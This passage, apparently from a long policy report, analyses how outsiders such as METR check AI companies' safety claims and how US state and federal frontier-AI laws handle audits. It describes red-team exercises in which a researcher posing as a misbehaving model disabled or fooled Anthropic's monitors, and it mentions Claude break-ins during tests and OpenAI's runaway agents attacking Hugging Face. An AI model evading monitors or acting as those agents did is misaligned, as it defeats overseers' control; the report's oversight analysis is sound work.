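In both reviews Anthropic seems to have been right, but a member of the public who read its report carefully would not have had good reason to believe it.

### How much a reader could learn about monitoring

Monitoring is the clearest example of what each level of access adds. Anthropic runs software that watches its AI agents for misbehaviour, and the fifth of its eight claims depends on that software working. The public report has a long appendix on the monitoring and its limitations, but readers can't run the monitors or see everything the monitors missed.

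The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has said that it redacted parts of an earlier report because of misuse risk and commercial sensitivity. Nothing in METR's review shows that Anthropic removed these examples to look better, but leaving them out made the public version more reassuring than the full text supported.

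In March, METR described how one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitors by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, according to a June progress report by METR (2026). But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had monitored those notes too. METR concluded that models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. In October, staff from METR and Redwood Research reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

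A person imitating a misaligned model can show that a weakness exists, but not whether a real model would find it, try to use it, or learn to plan without writing out its reasoning in readable form. There is no accepted method yet for answering these questions, so more access would not have settled them.

### How much AI was speeding up research

METR had far better access for its next project, a study of how much AI was accelerating AI development. Four of its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company gave them data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Such acceleration bears on every other risk, because faster progress leaves less time between a low risk rating and the models that make it obsolete.

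On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the estimate is based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain.

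Both sides of the comparison have problems. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder work, and progress during the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff polls gave a much more dramatic figure. Users of the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had answered casually and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

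Anthropic gave a lower estimate in its August report, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

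The two headline figures measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the company's own past pace. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. METR based its finding of an understatement on internal data, not on the difference between these two figures. But without an agreed measure, a company could report the lower figure without saying anything false.

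The choice of measure also affects when Anthropic's policy requires more of the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report had announced an update to the threshold for automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

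### Evidence that outsiders could not check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, METR could say it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but readers could not examine its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Infobae reports that METR thought the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" and so increase the risk that worried METR.

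That is a serious argument, but it conflicts with what standards need. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity in September, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that evidence should be public. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from published documents, since competitors find it hard to share them privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, can join the discussion only if they can see the evidence. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators.

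McCandlish's argument is strongest for details of training methods, which a competitor could copy, and weaker for examples of failed monitoring. These examples might help somebody evade the monitors, but they would not help a rival train a better model, and other companies could use them to fix the same weakness. A disclosure rule could treat the two kinds of evidence differently.

Publishing everything would not have removed the uncertainty, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers had both seen the redacted data and were unsure how to interpret it. More readers might have produced better interpretations, but they too would have lacked an agreed method.

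Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to discover a fourth break-in by Claude. The company had found the three it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

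### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants independent experts to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

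Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessors. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

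| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment | The internal August report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's study of acceleration | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
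| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The embedded team's terms are clearly better than those of the two earlier projects. METR can also explain what kind of material Anthropic has removed and give its own view on whether the removal was justified. Details of compute and training will be the difficult cases, because Anthropic says it can't share them publicly, but they don't obviously fit the narrow categories reported in the press. If Anthropic can still remove them, METR's next study of acceleration could have the same gaps.

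Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the agreement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties that would disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

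Money is less of a problem, because METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its record is also somewhat reassuring, since it published a harsh verdict on the misalignment section while Anthropic still held a veto. But METR now assesses both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about both. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that laws on independent auditing are developing slowly and that access depends on company policy for now.

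### Models that only the company uses

Companies make most disclosures when they release a model, so these disclosures miss much of what METR found. Three of the models behind METR's estimate had finished training between July and October, and Anthropic had released none of them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the acceleration as 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

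METR has also tried assessing whole companies at regular intervals. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then published a joint report. METR considers regular company-wide assessments more promising than testing one model just before release.

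Those subjects would be a reasonable start for a disclosure rule on internal use. Any company can already say how it uses its best unreleased model and which of the model's activities it monitors. The pace of improvement is harder to report, because companies would first have to agree on a common measure. Developers could publish the figure with its margin of error and keep the training methods behind it confidential, much as METR's November report did.

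Nathan Calvin of Encode says the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 does little of this and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility and had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic must still send California confidential summaries of the risk from internal use, so state officials may know more about the unreleased models than the public does.

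## New York, Illinois and the move to independent audits

METR sees Anthropic's internal evidence with Anthropic's permission, which the company can withdraw. Illinois has made a version of that outside check compulsory. Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. New York finished its frontier law in March, so readers can now compare three states' laws to see whether legislators built on the first interim rule or just copied it.

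### One template in three states

New York and Illinois mostly copied California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that the three states use "the same core regulatory template" and that Illinois adds an audit requirement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
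| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Same | Same, with some summaries in machine-readable form |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
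| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |

Published accounts disagree on three of these entries. Capitol News Illinois and National Law Review date the Illinois signing to 6 July, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either of the other states. National Law Review gives 2028 as the start of incident reporting in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures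 Act* gives that date only for the framework and the audit, so incident reporting appears to start with the rest of the act in 2027.

The shorter reporting deadline helps less than it seems to, because Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, including the condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury. If the July attack on Hugging Face had counted as an incident, a 72-hour rule would have given the state a report by about 23 July instead of 4 August. Illinois legislators could not have learned from the attack, because Pritzker signed the act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Fixing the definition now means persuading several legislatures instead of one.

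A shared text lets a developer write one framework for all three states and lets legislators elsewhere adopt language that a governor has already signed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the common model as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Critics of interim rules predicted something close to this, except that the states are producing the national norm without Congress.

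### What New York gave up

New York's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against "critical harm", which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* defines as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

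Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's. It removed the safeguard duty and the bar on release, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

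A change to the bill's test for which developers it covers matters nearly as much. The bill originally used a spending threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That threshold would have covered a well-funded start-up with few customers, which California's revenue test exempts from most duties.

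The original bill also defined a safety incident more broadly. It counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the Hugging Face attack showed such an increased risk, but it would have found it much harder to argue that the attack was not the kind of event the definition covered.

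New York lost some points but kept the 72-hour deadline. Adopting California's definition of catastrophe also lowered the threshold from 100 casualties to just over 50. The amended act assigns an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

SB 53 was the stated reason for the change. When she signed the bill, Hochul presented it as building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark for the leading technology states. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, calls the result a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead. The phrase usually describes states tightening their rules to match California's, but New York weakened most of its rules to do so.

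It is harder to say what Hochul would have done without SB 53. Technology investors had campaigned against the bill, and eight days before she signed it President Trump had issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. She might have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and left New York with no rule. Even so, New York is the best evidence of entrenchment so far, because the legislature had already passed the stronger rule and Hochul gave consistency with the weaker one as her reason for replacing it.

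John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the approach that the states settled on. His report *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing a maximum chemistry score into a statute, but a weaker one against the clause that New York dropped, because "unreasonable risk" prescribes no test or number and would not go out of date when the models change. The clause's weakness is its vagueness, since a court would have to decide what was reasonable without an agreed standard.

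### How audits dropped out of California's bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits, and auditors would have checked compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including a duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. After Newsom vetoed the bill, legislators in several states moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

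In 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to add a weaker audit, which would have checked only whether a company followed its own safety protocol, but they removed it before passing the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying against the bill weakened it.

California bills outside frontier AI also lost their audit clauses. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, lists SB 53 and three other recent bills that lost them, two on companion chatbots and one on health care. To explain the pattern, it quotes the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, which had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle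 was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

The business groups had a point, but some of them then objected to a proposal for filling the gap. An early version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber said that seven people could not have the necessary expertise, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet, another trade group, warned of incompatible state standards. Each objection is reasonable on its own, but if California accepted them all, it would have to wait years for somebody else to write standards before it could require audits.

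### The Illinois audit

Illinois went ahead without waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and by then Anthropic had moved well beyond its 2025 proposal. In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency" and require testing and auditing, with power to block a release, modeled on aviation regulation. Under entrenchment theory, we would not expect the leading advocate of starting with disclosure to ask for much more within a year.

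The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have shown its competence, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although hardly any exist yet for frontier AI.

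The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework and the duty to follow it, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company told the state about every reportable incident. That seems an odd omission after OpenAI gave California investigators about three times as many cases as it had published.

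The company must show the auditor everything reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read it on company premises and may restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must explain any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the methods used.

The public and the state see less than the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. National Law Review reports that the state gets the full report, but under the act even a copy that officials request may be redacted. The company decides what to remove, within categories such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must describe and justify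 each redaction as far as it safely can. An investigator could probably still get the full text through a court.

The duty applies almost 18 months after the signing, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first published report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. SB 1047's audits would have started two years earlier.

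A clause in the Illinois law could make its audit requirement harder to weaken later. It will let developers comply with federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include independent audits that are at least as strict. California's equivalent clause concerns only incident reporting. Congress could still override both laws.

### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework". MLex (2026) connects the new laws with OpenAI's runaway agents, although the legislature was working on both bills before the attack became public.

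Despite that headline, neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verification organisation or have an audit to build or run an AI system in California. The final text drops the planned commission and its two sets of standards. Instead, it gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk.

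An applicant for that status must say which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency must consider whether the applicant is competent and independent. The state will therefore approve the people who choose the evaluation methods, rather than choosing the methods itself as the earlier draft proposed. Companies may still want a voluntary audit because courts can consider one as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, when someone sues over harm from an AI system.

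AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law. Auditors must sign their reports and avoid conflicts of interest, and the agency can remove them from the register for misconduct. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the independence rules became looser. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only bars them from seeking one during the audit.

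California is building an auditing profession before requiring anyone to use it, so it may get good auditors who have little frontier work to do. Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open, and its first audits may be poor.

### What an auditor can check without a standard

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. Verification would help with problems that earlier cases exposed. The Midas Project could not find out whether OpenAI ever assigned GPT-6 Astra a tier for loss of control, but an Illinois auditor could ask for the internal assessment and report whether one existed. An auditor could also check that a company's monitoring was running on the tests it was supposed to cover.

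But an auditor can do little about a vague promise. In the earlier hypothetical, two developers released equally risky models without a chemistry filter. The one that had set itself a numerical limit would fail its audit, while the one that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards would probably get a clean report. That official-looking report would make the second company appear safer to the public.

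Audits could add to the pressure on companies to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is riskier when an auditor will read the internal records every year. Illinois could have countered this by requiring measurable thresholds, but it copied California's list of subjects without adding thresholds.

Supporters of audits reply that auditors can develop standards as they work. Financial auditing is a good precedent. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million in assets, much of it stock in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. The next year, the accountants' professional body made physical checks of stock a normal part of an audit, without needing a statute to set out how.

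Something similar could happen with AI. Illinois's published reports must describe the auditor's methods, so regulators and rivals could come to expect a careful auditor's approach from the others. In California, designated organisations will have to send the state annual summaries of their standards and methods, and working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help to identify standards. These measures provide ways to turn practice into agreed written standards, which SB 53 did not.

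The analogy is limited, though, because accountants in 1939 could simply check whether the stock was in the warehouse. An AI auditor can likewise confirm that a company ran a test, but not that passing it means the model is safe. Restrictions on note-taking and copying may also stop auditors from applying what they learn at one developer to the next. Illinois also doesn't forbid a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Financial auditors were also tempted to be lenient to keep clients, and after Enron's collapse Congress created a public board in 2002 to set their standards and inspect their work.

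Auditors could also give a reasoned opinion on safety before anyone agrees on a standard. METR did this when it judged Anthropic's argument about misalignment inadequate but agreed that the risk was probably low. A compliance audit of the same company might have found nothing wrong. The policy framework Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay would require evaluators to assess the rigour of a developer's risk report and say whether they disagree with its rating of each risk. An Illinois auditor has no such duty, although the act does not prevent one from adding an opinion.

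## The federal bill, the White House accord and an industry standards body

The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer kept its promises. A bill in Congress would also make the largest developers hire someone to judge whether those promises are good enough. In exchange, states would lose the power to write their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules for frontier developers. A weak federal law could therefore stop all 50 states from setting stricter rules, while a weak state law leaves the other 49 free to do so.

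Congress had already considered overriding state AI laws without replacing them. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order could put pressure on states but couldn't repeal their statutes, so reliable preemption still required Congress.

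### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but this time accepted real duties for developers, while Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight, accepted preemption.

The frontier provisions started from California's template. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor that the federal testing centre would license. For three years after enactment, the law would override state laws that specifically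 regulate how companies develop AI models.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the federal bill was the best federal framework yet proposed but still opposed passing it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that courts would read the bill's preemption clause broadly. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state rule on chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

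Bullock worried more about preempting laws that states had not yet written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so broad preemption could lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

### Which terms survived

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills for different committees. The frontier safety provisions became H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the co-sponsors. The bill differs from the draft on nearly every important term.

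| Term | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a safety framework | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, across three years |
| Audit of compliance | By a licensed organisation | By any competent independent auditor, every year |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | For all large developers | Only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, across three years |
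| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Emergency orders against a model | None listed | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting breaches of federal AI law | None |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
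| Sunset clause | Three years | None |

The bill is stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. It would cover a well-funded start-up with about $17 million in annual sales, a thirtieth of California's threshold. It would also count stolen weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one was injured, which SB 53 does not. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had lost control of its agents. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department in confidence, and Congress would receive only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2028.

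The penalties would also be harder to ignore than SB 53's, which are capped at $1 million per violation, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that went a year without a required framework could owe $365 million, though that is only about 0.7% of annual revenue for a company of OpenAI's size.

The bill is meant to supply the minimum requirements for safety frameworks that SB 53 lacks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue them and would then review them every year. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, as the kind of company that federal rules could force to be more specific. Six months is a short time, given how slowly NIST's misuse guidelines have moved, and an official in a hurry might just list the headings that a framework must contain.

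### A standard in words

The licensed organisation would have to judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

This would change the outcome for the hypothetical developer that promised only "appropriate" safeguards and released a model scoring 67% on chemistry questions without a filter. An Illinois auditor would probably find that it had kept its promise. A federal verification organisation would have to ask whether the model was acceptable without the filter, and could recommend adding one.

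It would have few tools for measuring the risk, though. Suppose an attack using the model would kill 1,000 people. If the model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, and almost any useful model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, and the answer is much less clear. Nobody can yet derive either probability from a model's score on a chemistry benchmark. The bill handles this by having each licence applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate.

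Auditors would have a reason to be strict. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Bullock expects Illinois's system, which has no licensing or detailed rules, to reward whichever auditor causes its clients the least trouble.

The bill is less clear about what happens to a developer that ignores the auditor. The developer must describe in writing how it has responded or intends to respond, and the auditor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill lists penalties for refusing access or failing to file these documents, but not for leaving a weakness in place. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, the government's main power is an emergency order, which requires an "imminent"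 catastrophic risk. Without either, a developer could report on time that it failed its assessment and keep selling the model.

The bill is weaker than state law in other ways. It penalises developers' false statements only in the reports that accompany a model's release, large developers' registration statements, and the largest developers' responses to their assessments. SB 53 covers any materially misleading statement a large developer makes about whether it follows its framework. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it.

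### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The words "floor" and "ceiling" describe how a federal law affects stricter state laws. Suppose Congress requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, and California requires a report within 24. California can enforce its deadline if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling, in which case the 72-hour deadline applies in every state until Congress changes the law.

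Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused the June draft of turning the states' floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also set a ceiling, but a narrower one. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. This is meant to displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, which are named in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A state might argue that a duty already in force isn't "new", although the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such duties.

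The clause's literal wording leaves states more room than critics of the draft feared. New York's original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition is not a duty to disclose, hire an auditor or report an incident, so a state could perhaps still enact it. A developer would argue that such a rule conflicts with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. State whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside the three areas.

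Supporters of preemption say companies need one set of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that a "patchwork" of fifty state laws would make the United States fall behind China. A patchwork is not yet much of a problem for frontier safety, because the three states with frontier safety laws use almost the same text. It would become one if those laws diverged, for instance if Illinois and New York wrote different audit rules.

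A better argument for federal action, from Bullock, is that no state can match the federal government's capacity to write and run complicated technical rules. That supports having a federal law, but Congress can pass one without stopping states from going further. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which states give up a type of rule only where Congress replaces it with a robust federal one. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the draft did.

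The history so far gives the entrenchment argument only partial support. SB 53 became the template, and Bullock found that parts of the draft copied it almost word for word. But the federal sponsors added audits, minimum requirements and emergency powers. Each federal proposal also offered more in exchange for preemption than the last. The 2025 moratorium offered the states nothing, the draft offered audits and a three-year limit, and the bill offers stronger duties and overrides fewer laws. State laws may have helped bring about these better offers, because the industry wanted Congress to replace them.

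### The missing sunset

The bill narrowed preemption but made it permanent. The June draft would have restored states' powers after three years unless Congress extended the ban.

A sunset clause addresses the worry about entrenchment by changing what happens when legislators do nothing. A weak law normally stays in force until someone gathers the votes to strengthen it, but with a sunset clause it expires unless its supporters gather the votes to keep it. The clause also limits a bad bargain to three years.

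Developers' bargaining power at renewal depends on which parts of the draft expire. According to Trahan's summary, only the draft's preemption of state law would expire, while Broadband Breakfast reports that the transparency and audit duties would have expired too. If only preemption expires, developers keep their federal duties and also face new state laws, so they have to offer Congress something in return for renewal. If the duties expire too, developers can hold out for weaker ones, because a deadlock would leave them with no federal rules.

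Congress may also renew a law without reviewing it, or let it lapse over an unrelated quarrel. The June draft, for example, would have extended a 2015 law, due to expire in 2025, that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that political objections to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had helped hold up a long-term renewal. That dispute had little to do with whether companies should share threat information.

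The three-year preemption could also delay state audits by more than three years. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, preemption would have ended in January 2030. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signing its audit law and the start of the duty, so if another state passed a similar law as soon as it regained the power, audits there might not begin until the middle of 2031. An ISO committee that started work on the day of enactment, on the slowest of its three tracks, would publish its standard just as preemption ended, so Congress would be deciding on renewal with almost no experience of the standard in use.

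The FRONTIER Act contains much of what a good renewal debate would need. Besides the annual incident summary, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there are enough verification organisations and whether they are independent of the AI industry. But the bill sets no date by which Congress must act on these reports. The yearly review of the framework rules partly makes up for this, since an Under Secretary could tighten them without a vote. However, a different Under Secretary could also loosen them without a vote, and states couldn't step in.

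### The November rewrite and the midterm elections

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Later that month, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

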